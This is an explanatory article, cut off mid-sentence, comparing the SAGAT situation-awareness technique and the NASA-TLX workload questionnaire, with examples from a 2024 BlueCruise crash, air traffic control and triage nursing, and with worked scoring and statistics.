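# Measuring situation awareness and mental workload in automated systems: SAGAT and the NASA-TLX compared

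## Situation awareness, mental workload and the operator who supervises automation

Situation awareness and mental workload are concepts from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Situation awareness (SA) is knowing what is going on in a changing task. Mental workload is the burden that reaching a given level of performance on that task places on a person. Researchers measure both to find out whether a cockpit, a control room or a driver-assistance system leaves its operator able to do the job. Two of the best-known instruments date from the late 1980s. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed at the aircraft maker Northrop, an experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the displays, questions the operator about the situation and checks the answers against the actual state of the simulation. The NASA Task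 Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire with six scales on which people rate how demanding a task was. Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center and Lowell Staveland of San Jose State University introduced it in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988), drawing on ratings from 16 experiments.

A recent road crash shows why such measurements are useful. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed it in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, was steering and holding the speed, while the driver was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. A Honda CR-V was stationary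 in the same lane. The road was straight and lit by street lights, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, changed lanes and missed the Honda. Neither the Ford's driver nor BlueCruise braked or steered away before the Ford hit the Honda, and the Honda's driver died.

The Ford's eye-tracking camera showed that the driver looked at the road for a total of one second in the last five. His gaze alternated between the centre console, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He had been following directions to a charging station. Ford's monitoring software still classed him as attentive, because a forward glance of just 0.2 seconds reset its timer. According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said that "he was definitely paying attention to the road".

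The camera record gives some evidence of whether the operator knew what was going on, but none of how hard he was working.

### Situation awareness and its three levels

Endsley defined situation awareness (SA) in 1988 and restated the definition at a 1995 conference on measuring it (Garland and Endsley, eds., 1995, *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*). Under this definition, a person with good SA notices the things around them that matter at the time (Level 1), understands what they mean (Level 2) and can predict what state they will soon be in (Level 3).

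On Interstate 10, Level 1 meant noticing a vehicle in the lane. The driver barely did, telling the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Level 2 meant recognizing that the vehicle was not moving, which is hard on an empty road at night because a driver has little to go on except how fast the object seems to grow. Level 2 also included understanding the state of the automation. Ford had designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, largely to keep the car from braking for road signs and bridges. A driver who fully understood the situation would therefore have known that the car was not going to slow down for the Honda. Level 3 meant using all this to foresee a collision a few seconds ahead.

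*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023), a guide for people who test military systems, limits SA in this sense to the information critical to the task at hand. For an air traffic controller, that means where the aircraft are, where they are headed and whether two of their paths will cross.

In the 1995 proceedings, Charles Billings uses Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual SA. Ideal SA matches reality perfectly, attainable SA is what a perfect observer could have drawn from the available information, and actual SA is what a fallible person has. Where actual SA falls short of attainable SA, Billings looks to training or to the way displays present information. Where even attainable SA is too low, information is missing and the fault usually lies in the design. The San Antonio crash arguably involved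 both problems. The Honda was visible, but the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph rule, so a driver who had studied both the road and the manual might still have expected the car to brake.

Expectation also affects what people notice. In an experiment the NTSB cites, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) gave people brief views of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. Traffic was sparse that night, and hardly anyone would have been looking for a car standing in the centre lane of a motorway.

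### Mental workload

Hart and Staveland define workload as the cost that a human operator incurs to achieve a particular level of performance. They deliberately treat workload as a property of the person rather than the task. It arises from the interaction between the task's requirements, the circumstances, and the person's skills, behaviour and perceptions, so two people can do identical work and experience different workloads. The Ford driver lived in Houston and was looking for a charger in another city, where a local might have found one after barely looking at the map. Hart and Staveland add that operators who believe they have too much to do may drop tasks or settle for poorer performance, even when the objective demands are low.

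Nobody asked the San Antonio driver about his workload, and the record is consistent with two opposite explanations. Perhaps he had too little to do because the car held its lane and speed, and his attention drifted to the screen. Or perhaps the navigation took up all the attention he had. Both are compatible with Endsley's review of SA theory for the 1995 conference, according to which SA and workload can vary independently over a wide range, and SA is necessarily at risk only when demands exceed what the person can handle. Low SA can accompany low workload, when an operator is bored or unmotivated, or high workload, when there is more information than anyone could take in. Good SA can also come easily or only with great effort.

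This is the main reason for measuring both SA and workload. A designer who measured only SA would see the same poor score for an idle driver and an overloaded one. More tasks might help the idle driver but would make things worse for the overloaded one.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of noticing a fault and taking over after watching automation do the work. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, divide it into detecting that the system has failed and working out what state it is in. They also list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, where the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the crew mistook the mode of automation that was still working. In San Antonio, too, investigators found no mechanical defect. The car had met a situation that was probably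 beyond what its collision-avoidance system could handle.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, trace the problem to a loss of manual skill and a loss of SA. They suggest that SA may fall because people are poor at monitoring for long periods, become complacent, receive different feedback under automation, or shift from active to passive information processing. In their experiment, which used an expert system to automate a navigation task, low SA was associated with slower decisions after the system failed. They judged the shift to passive processing the most likely cause of the SA loss.

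Performance scores can miss all of this while the automation works. The Ford kept its lane and an almost constant speed until the impact. A tester who scored the drive on lane position and speed would have given it high marks until then, but would have been measuring BlueCruise's performance rather than the driver's.

Performance is an imperfect guide to SA in any system, automated or not. Operators can make up for a bad display by working harder, which hides its faults during a short simulator test. Outcomes also depend on luck. In Endsley's examples, a disoriented pilot is in far more danger at low altitude than at high altitude, and a fighter pilot who has lost track of an opponent may come to no harm if the opponent is equally lost. A bad outcome does not prove poor SA either. In a study of human error in aircraft accidents, Endsley found that 26.6% involved a poor decision by a crew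 that appeared to understand the situation well enough. Endsley therefore calls the link between SA and performance probabilistic, meaning that good SA makes a good result more likely but does not guarantee it. Green and colleagues conclude that testers should not assume good SA from good performance alone.

### How to judge a measure of something unobservable

If performance cannot substitute for measures of SA and workload, researchers need to measure both, but neither can be observed directly. Gary Reid, who had worked on workload measurement for the US Air Force since 1980, began his paper on what SA researchers could learn from workload research with this problem. Both are hypothetical constructs, which researchers infer from what people do and report. Reid thought it made more sense to judge such constructs by how useful they are than to call them correct or incorrect. When his laboratory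 reviewed the workload rating scales then in use, it found that test teams had mostly invented a new one for each programme, so nobody could say how a given scale would behave elsewhere.

Mental workload is harder to measure than situation awareness. A simulator can log the position of every vehicle, so an experimenter can check an operator's answers against the log, although the awareness behind those answers must still be inferred. Hart and Staveland concede that there is no "actual" workload to compare a rating with, no physical unit for it and no clear zero point.

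An imaginary experiment helps distinguish several common terms for judging measures. Suppose researchers recreate the San Antonio drive in a simulator to compare two driver monitors. One resets its timer after a 0.2-second glance, as Ford's did. The other requires a two-second look at the road, as the European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP does for repeated short distractions.

A measure of SA has *sensitivity* if it yields different scores for the two monitors when the drivers' awareness differs. It has *diagnosticity* if it also shows how their awareness differs, for instance that drivers with the stricter monitor see the stopped car no more often but realise sooner that it is stationary. *Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts something else that matters, such as which drivers brake in time. *Intrusiveness* is how much taking the measurement changes the behaviour under study.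 For example, a driver who has just answered a question about the car ahead will probably look at it. Reid takes sensitivity, diagnosticity and intrusiveness from a 1984 list by Thomas Eggemeier, which also includes two practical criteria: how much equipment and preparation a measure needs, and whether operators will tolerate it.

*Reliability* means that a measure gives consistent results when nothing relevant has changed. It is hard to be sure that nothing has changed when measuring a state of mind. Reid describes a volunteer who did the same laboratory task on a Friday and the following Monday, and rated the workload much higher on Monday using the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, another rating method. The volunteer had spent the weekend ill in bed. A sceptic would call the Monday rating biased, but one could equally say that the task really was harder for a sick person, as one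 would expect if workload is defined as personal cost.

A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. Reid tests for this by varying the task systematically and checking that scores change where they should and only there. When people complained that his workload measure only confirmed the obvious, he replied that it should, because a measure that misses obvious differences cannot be trusted when the answer is in doubt. He did not expect this process ever to validate a measure once and for all.

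### Is situation awareness real?

Some researchers doubt that SA is a single thing that can be measured. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who in 1991 called SA critical but ill-defined, came to treat the term as a label for a variety of cognitive activities. John Flach, in the 1995 proceedings, warned of circular reasoning. A pilot fails to respond to a threat, an observer blames a lack of SA, and the only evidence for the lack is the failure to respond. He compared this use of SA to caloric, the fluid that physicists once invoked to explain heat. Sidney Dekker has since argued that investigators who write "loss of situation awareness" in an accident report are often reporting little more than that the operator did not know then what they know now. Endsley responds by separating the state from the processes that lead to it. Two people may search their displays quite differently and end up knowing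 the same things, and an experimenter can ask them what they know at a given moment. The circularity objection is strong when poor SA is diagnosed from the crash itself. It is much weaker when the evidence is independent of the outcome, as the camera record was in San Antonio, or as answers are when an experimenter collects them before anything has gone wrong. Such answers may turn out to predict nothing, but they can be tested against later events, unlike an explanation made after the fact.

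## How a SAGAT test is built, run and scored

Building a SAGAT test starts with an analysis of what operators are trying to achieve and what they need to know to achieve it. This happens long before anyone runs a simulation, because SAGAT answers are only as informative as the queries. For example, an air traffic controller may know that two aircraft are about to come too close but be unable to recall one of their callsigns. A test that asked mostly about callsigns would mark that controller down for something of little consequence.

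### From goals to queries

Endsley's method for this is goal-directed task analysis. The analyst lists the operator's goals, breaks each into subgoals, and identifies the decisions each subgoal involves and the information those decisions require. Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, did this for the controllers who handle aircraft between airports. They interviewed eight experienced controllers who were then teaching at the academy of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Each interview lasted an hour and a half and followed a replay of one or two real incidents to jog the controller's memory. In a second session of the same length, the controllers corrected and extended the resulting breakdown. Experts tend to over-generalise when they describe their own work, so Endsley and Rodgers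 also checked the analysis against seven videotaped simulations. Finally, they sent the draft to all eight controllers for review.

One goal in the analysis is to avoid conflicts between aircraft. A subgoal is to assess separation, which includes deciding whether the vertical gap between two aircraft meets the required minimum. For that, a controller needs to know each aircraft's altitude and rate of climb (Level 1), the present gap between them (Level 2) and the gap further along their routes (Level 3). Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 33,000 feet while another, on a crossing path, is climbing through 30,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute. The present gap is 3,000 feet, but in two minutes it will be zero. A controller could report both altitudes correctly and still miss the danger, so a test needs queries at all three levels.

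Endsley and Rodgers recorded goals rather than tasks, and as far as possible they ignored the technology. They asked what controllers would ideally like to know, even if no existing display could show it, and did not ask whether the information came from radar, paper strips or the radio. This matters if the queries will later be used to compare an old display with a new one, because queries based on what the old one shows would give it an unfair advantage. The analysis also left out static knowledge, such as rules and procedures, and concentrated on information that changes.

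All this takes a lot of expert time, about 24 hours of interviews in this case. Endsley's *Situation Awareness Measurement* supplies a database of existing queries for fields including aviation, driving, power systems and health care, so researchers in those fields can now save part of the effort.

The FAA later used SAGAT to test a new controller display. Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues (2000), in *Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control*, simulated a future in which pilots keep their own distance from one another. Controllers mostly watch, and step in with advisories that pilots are free to ignore. The new display added a small window that listed the altitude, heading or speed that each manoeuvring aircraft was aiming for. The study had 16 queries, some of them in several parts. Eight of the questions, slightly reworded, are:

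| Query | SA level | Why a controller needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is this aircraft's altitude? | 1 | To judge vertical separation |
| What is its heading? | 1 | To see whether paths will cross |
| Is it climbing, descending or level? | 1 | To work out where it will be shortly |
| Which aircraft have advisories for situations that remain unresolved? | 2 | To keep track of open problems |
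| Which aircraft are conforming to their advisories? | 2 | To decide whether to step in again |
| Which pairs have lost separation, or will lose it on their current courses? | 2 and 3 | To prevent a collision |
| Which aircraft must go to another sector within two minutes? | 3 | To hand them over in time |
| Which aircraft will weather affect in the next five minutes? | 3 | To plan a change of route |

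Endsley and colleagues put Levels 2 and 3 in a single group, but the wording usually shows which is which.

### Weeding out bad queries

A first draft usually contains queries that do not work. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* repeats Endsley's requirements that a query should be relevant to the operator's SA, clear, objective, and easy to score as right or wrong. "Is traffic heavy?" is a poor query because the answer is subjective and hard to score.

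In *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)*, Alfuraydi and Al-Moteri (2025) describe how they narrowed 35 queries to 27 for a study of nurses who decide how urgently patients need treatment at two Saudi emergency departments. They dropped five queries that a pilot test showed did not apply. One SA specialist and two emergency nurses then rated the remaining 30 for relevance, and three were dropped for scoring below 0.6 on a content validity index. This index is normally the share of experts who consider an item relevant, so at most one of the three experts would have considered each dropped query relevant. Each freeze used three Level 1 queries, two Level 2 queries and one Level 3 query from the final set.

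At Level 1, nurses had to give the patient's current blood pressure or say where the electrocardiogram machine was. At Level 2, they had to place the patient on the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, which hospitals in Saudi Arabia commonly use to rank urgency. For another query, they had to identify which clinical findings threatened the patient.

Expert review is good at catching irrelevant queries, but it can't show whether a query is too easy or too hard to distinguish between people. People can also still disagree about which queries are relevant. For example, the observer had rearranged equipment in the triage room before asking about it, but a nurse who didn't notice might still have understood the patient's condition very well.

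### Running the freezes

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 systematic reviews of SA measurement and found that most gave no details of how researchers had administered the tools. These details matter for SAGAT because many of its rules exist to stop the test from changing what it measures. Endsley set out the rules in her paper on SAGAT in Garland and Endsley.

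Participants first need an explanation of every query, and then practice. Endsley finds that three to five practice freezes are usually enough to make people comfortable and clear up doubts about how to answer. Without this preparation, the first wrong answers may reflect confusion about the queries rather than about the situation. The experimenter also tells participants to do their main task as they normally would and to treat the queries as secondary.

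Freezes should come at random times. In earlier studies, when freezes coincided with particular events or came at the same point in every trial, participants worked out the pattern. They could then prepare for the questions, and the freeze itself could become a cue that improved their SA. Random timing also samples both quiet and busy moments, which the analyst can separate afterwards.

Not everyone follows this rule. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, experimenters froze a flight simulator at six predefined points, each at the end of an examination topic, so an alert participant could have predicted the later ones. Alfuraydi and Al-Moteri interrupted nurses during real work for about 30 seconds at a time, and chose non-critical moments to avoid interfering with patient care. That was sensible, but it means their scores describe awareness in the calmer parts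 of triage and may not hold for critical moments.

Endsley's informal rule is to have no freeze in the first three to five minutes of a trial, because people need time to build a picture of the situation. She also advises leaving at least a minute between freezes. She gives no separate reason for the gap, but presumably people also need time to rebuild the picture after an interruption.

During a freeze, all displays must be blank or out of sight, or the test would measure how fast people can look things up. If several operators share a simulation, the experimenter stops and questions them all at the same time and forbids talking, so that they can't get answers from each other.

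Experimenters rarely have time to ask every query at each freeze, so Endsley recommends asking a random sample. Participants should try to answer every query they are given, including those that seem unimportant at the time. A pilot may think a question about one corner of the sky is pointless because he or she hasn't noticed an aircraft that has just appeared there. If experimenters asked only about the most urgent matters, participants would learn from the questions where to look once the simulation resumed.

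Experimenters with a special interest in one query may include it every time, but they should also include a random sample of the others, because people shift their attention towards whatever they expect to be asked about. Participants who expect questions about altitude, for example, may become more aware of it only by paying less attention to something else, and experimenters who asked only about altitude would miss that loss.

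Endsley also encourages participants to guess when they are unsure, because people make real decisions using default assumptions and experience as well as certain knowledge. A controller who has not checked an airliner's speed may still have a good idea of it from the type of aircraft, and will act on that idea.

Endsley generally advises resuming the simulation after a fixed time, however many questions the participant has answered. In the air traffic study, she and her colleagues instead let controllers finish every query, which took about five minutes. After the radar went blank, a computer showed a map with only the sector's boundaries and navigation points, and the controller marked where the aircraft were. The other queries then appeared in random order and referred to the aircraft on the controller's own map. Controllers had a few seconds to look at the radar again before the simulation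 restarted.

This arrangement makes the later queries depend on the first one. A controller who has forgotten an aircraft is never asked about its altitude. The analyst has to decide whether to count that aircraft as wrong on every query or only on location, and the choice could noticeably change the scores.

If a study also measures performance, Endsley suggests running half of the trials without freezes. Comparing the two halves shows whether the freezes affected performance.

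### Scoring the answers

For simple facts such as altitude, the simulator's log supplies the correct answer. The log often doesn't contain the answers to higher-level queries, so Endsley recommends that an experienced observer with access to all the information judge the correct answer. In the air traffic study, an expert filled in an answer form from the radar data and flight strips while the participant answered from memory.

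Level 3 queries need particular care because the predicted event may never happen. A controller who foresees that two aircraft will come too close will warn the pilots, and the aircraft may then pass safely. The log would show no loss of separation, although the prediction was sound. The queries and the expert's form avoid this problem by specifying that the aircraft stay on their current paths. Triage has no equivalent calculation, so Alfuraydi and Al-Moteri checked the nurses' projections with the physician assigned to the patient. A nurse who disagreed with the physician would presumably have been marked wrong, even if the nurse's projection later turned out to be correct.

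Numerical answers count as correct if they fall within a tolerance band around the true value. Endsley's example is a groundspeed within 10 mph. She prefers this to averaging the size of the errors, which is harder to deal with. If the band is so wide that nearly everyone passes, or so narrow that nearly everyone fails, the query can't show a difference between displays. It makes sense to set the band before seeing the data, based on how large an error would lead the operator to act differently.

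An unanswered query counts as wrong, but the score excludes queries that the experimenter did not ask at that freeze.

These rules reward guessing, and how much they reward it depends on the format of the query. Someone who doesn't know an aircraft's altitude will almost never guess it, but will get a yes-or-no question right half the time. If 40% of participants know the answer to a yes-or-no question and the rest guess, 70% of the answers will be correct. If only 10% know it, 55% will be correct. Guessing therefore reduces a 30-point difference in knowledge to 15 points in the scores.

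Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø adapted SAGAT differently for nuclear control rooms, in work also presented in Garland and Endsley. They ask operators how 35 plant measurements, such as the level in the pressuriser, compare with the recent past and with normal, and how they will develop over the next few minutes. A computer picks 12 of the resulting 105 questions at each freeze. An answer can be a hit (the operator reports a real change), a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection. From these, Collier and Follesø calculate a score for how well the operator distinguishes change from stability. An operator who reported a change everywhere would report every real one but also produce many false alarms. A simple percentage of correct answers can hide that habit if most of the questions concern measurements that really are changing.

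### Why one total can mislead

Researchers usually report SAGAT results query by query, because a combined score can hide a difference on a single query. In the air traffic study, controllers correctly identified whether aircraft were conforming to their advisories 6.1% of the time with the ordinary display and 18.8% of the time with the extra window. This was the only query on which the two displays differed significantly, and neither a combined Level 1 score nor a combined score for Levels 2 and 3 showed any effect. If one of eight queries improves by 12.7 percentage points and the others stay the same, their average rises by only 1.6 points.

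Adding up the scores also treats the queries as interchangeable. A display might help people track altitude but distract them from the weather, leaving the total unchanged. Endsley and colleagues found that the queries were relatively independent and saw little evidence to support combining them.

Reporting each query separately requires more statistical tests, which produce more false positives. The air traffic study compared the two displays on 19 SAGAT measures. If the display had no effect and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 62%. The conformance result has a p-value of roughly 0.03 and would not be significant after a standard correction for 19 tests. It is nonetheless more believable than an isolated result on aircraft type would have been, because the window listed the altitudes and headings that pilots were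 aiming for. The researchers could have made their case much stronger by naming conformance as the main query in advance. Even with the new window, controllers answered the conformance query incorrectly more than four times out of five.

Alfuraydi and Al-Moteri reported both separate scores and a total. Awareness of patient information was related to workload, stress and playing video games, while the total score was related to none of them. Nurses who did better on patient information also tended to do worse on comprehension, and these tendencies partly cancel out in a total. But only three of the 40 tests on the separate scores were significant, and two would be expected to be significant by chance, so the relationships missing from the total may be noise.

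*Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of touch-based warnings about road conditions for people doing something else in a self-driving car, takes a more careful approach. It reports a separate test for every query and adjusts for the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The p-value for the warnings was below 0.001 for a Level 1 query about an accident but above 0.99 for one about road construction, a difference that a single total score would have obscured.

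A total is easier to defend if the researcher wants to measure overall awareness and the queries suit that purpose. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes an attempt to predict overall SA from physiological measurements during a multitasking test. The researchers wrote 91 queries from a goal-directed task analysis and drew 18 at random after each trial, six per level. All the queries were yes-or-no, to keep difficulty similar across the levels. By contrast, the flight-simulator experimenters in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* added up the correct answers to 38 queries, so the total doesn't show whether training improved perception, comprehension or projection.

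### Is the difference between two designs real?

Every SAGAT answer is scored as right or wrong, so the data are binomial. Analysis of variance, the standard method for comparing averages, assumes that scores vary equally under all conditions. SAGAT scores can violate this assumption because the variance of a proportion *p* based on *n* answers is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which depends on *p*. For the same *n*, the variance at 18.8% correct is nearly three times as large as at 6.1%.

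Endsley's remedy is to transform the proportions before the analysis. Her text in Garland and Endsley prints the formula as arcsine(Y), but the usual form is the arcsine of the square root of the proportion. The square root is needed because it makes the variance approximately 1/(4*n*) whatever the proportion *p* is. Without it, the variance still changes with *p*. For simpler designs, Endsley also suggests alternatives such as the chi-square test.

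In an imaginary study, participants answer one query correctly 42 times out of 60 with display A and 33 times out of 60 with display B, so the proportions are 0.70 and 0.55. Their transformed values are about 0.991 and 0.835 radians, a difference of 0.156. The standard error of that difference is the square root of 1/240 + 1/240, or about 0.091. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a *z* of about 1.7 and a p-value of 0.09. This *z* is below the 5% threshold of 1.96, so display A's 15-point advantage is not statistically significant.

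Even this calculation assumes that all the answers are independent, but repeated answers from one person are not. Someone who loses track of altitudes at one freeze will probably do so at the next. Suppose ten people used display A and ten others used display B, each answered the query six times, and the correlation between two answers from the same person was 0.2. The 60 answers per display would then carry only about as much information as 30 independent ones, and *z* would fall to about 1.2. If the same ten people used both displays, differences in their general ability would largely cancel out, and the uncertainty would depend more on whether display A helped some of them more than others.

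Endsley and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each controller with himself or herself. But their method converts right and wrong answers to a proportion and then transforms it, which is a crude approximation when there are few answers. The modern choice is mixed-effects logistic regression, which works with the individual answers. It models the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer as the sum of a baseline, an effect of the display and an adjustment for each person. In the example, the odds are 42 to 18 with display A and 33 to 27 with display B, so the odds with A are about 1.9 times those with B. The model can also include an adjustment for each scenario or, if the analysis covers several queries, for each query.

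Experiments in other fields give an idea of how large these adjustments can be. In *Something's different*, which reports on a detection task, differences between participants accounted for 19% of the variation in accuracy and differences between test items for 17%. In *Intensionality is more cognitively demanding than false belief in adults*, where 35 people answered questions about sentences, differences between participants accounted for about half of the variation. The model can also let the effect being studied vary from person to person. *Effect of Fatigue on Word Production in Aphasia* did this for the effect of progress through a naming test. A SAGAT analyst would do the same for the effect of the display, but no model can estimate such variation precisely with only ten participants.

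Endsley reports that 30 to 60 samplings per query for each design have been adequate in past studies where the same people tested every design. That is enough to detect large differences. If 55% of answers are correct on the worse display, a study with 60 independent answers per display has an 80% chance of a significant result only if the better display reaches about 79%. With 30 answers per display, the better one would have to reach about 87%. An 80% chance of detecting the 15-point difference in the example would require about 160 answers per display.

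In the air traffic study, ten controllers each completed three trials per display, with four freezes per trial, for a total of 120 freezes per display. Controllers answered every query at every freeze, so each query received 120 answers per display, and a fourth trial would have raised that to 160. If each freeze had used a random half of the queries, getting about 160 answers per query would have taken eight trials per display, each with a scenario of about 45 minutes.

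## How the NASA-TLX is administered and scored

The NASA-TLX is much easier to run than SAGAT because it needs no simulator, no record of the true situation and no questions written for the task. Participants complete a task and then rate its workload by marking six lines, which took less than a minute in Hart and Staveland's experiments. A further round of choices, which took at most two minutes, lets the experimenter weight the six ratings by how much each source of workload mattered. NASA offers the questionnaire free on paper and as an iPhone app, and anyone may translate or change it without permission. Many researchers change it, so two published NASA-TLX scores may come from different calculations.

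### The six subscales

The questions below are shortened and reworded. Participants see longer definitions and can keep them at hand throughout the experiment.

| Subscale | Question | Left end | Right end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering or searching did the task take? | Low | High |
| Physical demand | How much pushing, pulling, turning or other bodily activity did it take? | Low | High |
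| Temporal demand | How much time pressure did the pace of the task put on you? | Low | High |
| Performance | How well did you meet the goals of the task, and how satisfied are you with that? | Good | Poor |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work, in mind and body, to do as well as you did? | Low | High |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged did you feel, rather than content and relaxed? | Low | High |

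The three demand scales describe what the task imposed, and the other three describe how the person coped with it. Ratings in the two groups can differ widely. For example, someone who gives up on a hard problem might rate its mental demand at 90 and their own effort at 20.

On the performance scale, perfect work scores 0 and complete failure scores 100, the reverse of what many people expect. Hart and Staveland chose this order because they wanted a high number to mean high workload on every scale, and workload is usually lower when people do well. On the other five scales a mark far to the right means "a lot", so a participant marking quickly may mark a good performance on the right too. The standard participant instructions in NASA's manual for the computer version include a warning that the order has confused some people.

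A participant who makes this mistake, marking 90 when they mean 10, adds 13 points to the plain average of the six ratings and up to 27 points to a weighted score. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, asked people to rate how demanding it was to fill in the NASA-TLX. Performance ratings varied widely in most of their conditions, which they took as a sign of confusion, and they recommend showing the definition on screen wherever a scale appears. Hertzum (2021) reviewed 87 studies of healthcare work and found that in 38% of those done in real-life settings, clinicians rated their performance as closer to poor than good. They may have judged themselves harshly, but some may have read the scale backwards. An experimenter who also records actual performance can look for people who did well but rated themselves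 near 100, and ask them what they meant.

### From a mark to a number

Hart and Staveland's participants marked an unnumbered 12 cm line with a word at each end, and the researchers converted the position to a number from 1 to 100. The line in NASA's manual has 21 tick marks that divide it into 20 equal intervals. Ratings run from 0 to 100, so each interval is worth 5 points. Researchers use different line designs and different rules for rounding marks that fall between ticks, and *Design Matters* (2025) warns that these differences may bias results.

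People can manage about twenty steps at most. With more, they drift towards round numbers, and an analyst who reads the line to the nearest point will record distinctions they did not make. Having too few steps is worse. The Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT), the rival method that Reid worked on, offers only low, medium and high. Most tasks lie in the middle and people tend to avoid extreme answers, so a three-step scale can give the same result for tasks that differ noticeably.

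NASA has participants read the scale definitions and practise on a few tasks before their ratings count. Hart and Staveland also suggest showing them examples of the range of tasks to come, because people judge a task against others they remember and will use different comparisons unless the experimenter provides them.

Participants can rate a task while they are doing it, after each segment or at the end. If it is impractical to interrupt the task, the experimenter can play back a video of the session and pause it for ratings. NASA reports that ratings given during a replay correlated highly with ratings given at the time in a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation. Without a replay, participants have to rely on memory, and each moment of a task tends to make the previous one harder to recall.

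### Fifteen comparisons and a weighted average

Six subscales make 15 possible pairs. The computer version shows the pairs one at a time in random order, and the participant picks the member of each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. A subscale's weight is the number of times the participant picked it, from 0 to 5. Each comparison adds one point to one subscale, so the six weights always add up to 15. If *w* is a subscale's weight and *r* its rating, the overall score is

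weighted score = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

In their appendix, Hart and Staveland describe an example task that requires a series of separate responses to signals 300 milliseconds apart.

| Subscale | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 5 | 70 | 350 |
| Performance | 1 | 50 | 50 |
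| Effort | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Frustration | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 15 | 255 | 730 |

The weighted score is 730 / 15, or 48.7. The Raw TLX, the plain average of the ratings, is 255 / 6, or 42.5. It is lower mainly because temporal demand, the highest rating, has a weight of one sixth in the raw score and one third in the weighted score.

Weights measure how much each factor contributes to a task's workload, while ratings measure the magnitude of each factor. When Hart and Staveland had people steer an unstable target on a screen, participants named physical demand as the main source of workload but rated it at only 26. The task was not very strenuous, but most of the strain it did cause came from moving the control.

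The weights in the example also contain an inconsistency. The participant chose temporal demand in all five of its comparisons, and chose performance only over physical demand. Mental demand, effort and frustration have three points each, which is possible only if each was chosen over one of the other two but not the other. The participant's choices among these three were therefore circular, perhaps favoring mental demand over effort, effort over frustration, and frustration over mental demand. This makes little difference to the score here, which would have been between 47.3 and 50.0 if the participant had ranked the three consistently.

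Consistent answers also have a drawback. They always produce the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the least important subscale doesn't count toward the score. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2022), in *Weight watchers*, object that the most important subscale always gets a weight of 0.33, whether it matters slightly more than the others or much more. They propose two methods from decision analysis, Swing and the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which let people state how much more one subscale matters than another. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, used Swing with 20 F/A-18 pilots, whose weights for mental demand ranged from 0.14 to 0.49. The highest weight possible with the 15 comparisons is 0.33.

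### How Hart and Staveland chose the scales

The research behind the index began with a survey asking people in a wide range of occupations which of 19 factors they considered equivalent to workload. More than 60% chose at least 14. If the word can mean so many things, a single rating of "workload" is hard to interpret, because one person may be reporting time pressure and another frustration.

In Hart and Staveland's 16 experiments, participants rated tasks on ten scales, one for overall workload and nine for its possible components: task difficulty, time pressure, performance, physical effort, mental effort, frustration, stress, fatigue and type of activity. The tasks ranged from mental arithmetic to simulated flight, and 247 people produced 3,461 sets of ratings. Before each experiment, participants compared the nine components in all 36 possible pairs and chose the one in each pair that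 was more relevant to workload as they understood it. Hart and Staveland weighted the ratings by these choices, hoping to correct for the different meanings people gave to "workload".

The weighted scores varied less from person to person than single ratings of overall workload did, with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) falling by an average of 20%. But the weighted scores were not substantially better at distinguishing between experimental conditions. In one tracking experiment, a change in difficulty that had a highly significant effect on performance accounted for only 9% of the variance in weighted scores and 6% of the variance in SWAT ratings.

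Hart and Staveland concluded that they should not have based the weights on people's general ideas about workload, because those ideas did not match what drove their ratings. Participants gave time pressure the highest weight before the experiments, but it added little to a prediction of their overall ratings once the other components were included. (Few of the experiments varied time pressure deliberately, so this comparison is somewhat biased against it.) The nature of the task affected ratings more than the person's definition of workload did. In the NASA-TLX comparisons, respondents therefore judge what contributed to the workload of the task they have just done.

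Another reason for the disappointing result is probably that many experiments compare the same person under easy and hard conditions, so differences in how people define workload largely cancel out even without weights.

To make the scale practical outside the laboratory, Hart and Staveland also cut the number of components to six:

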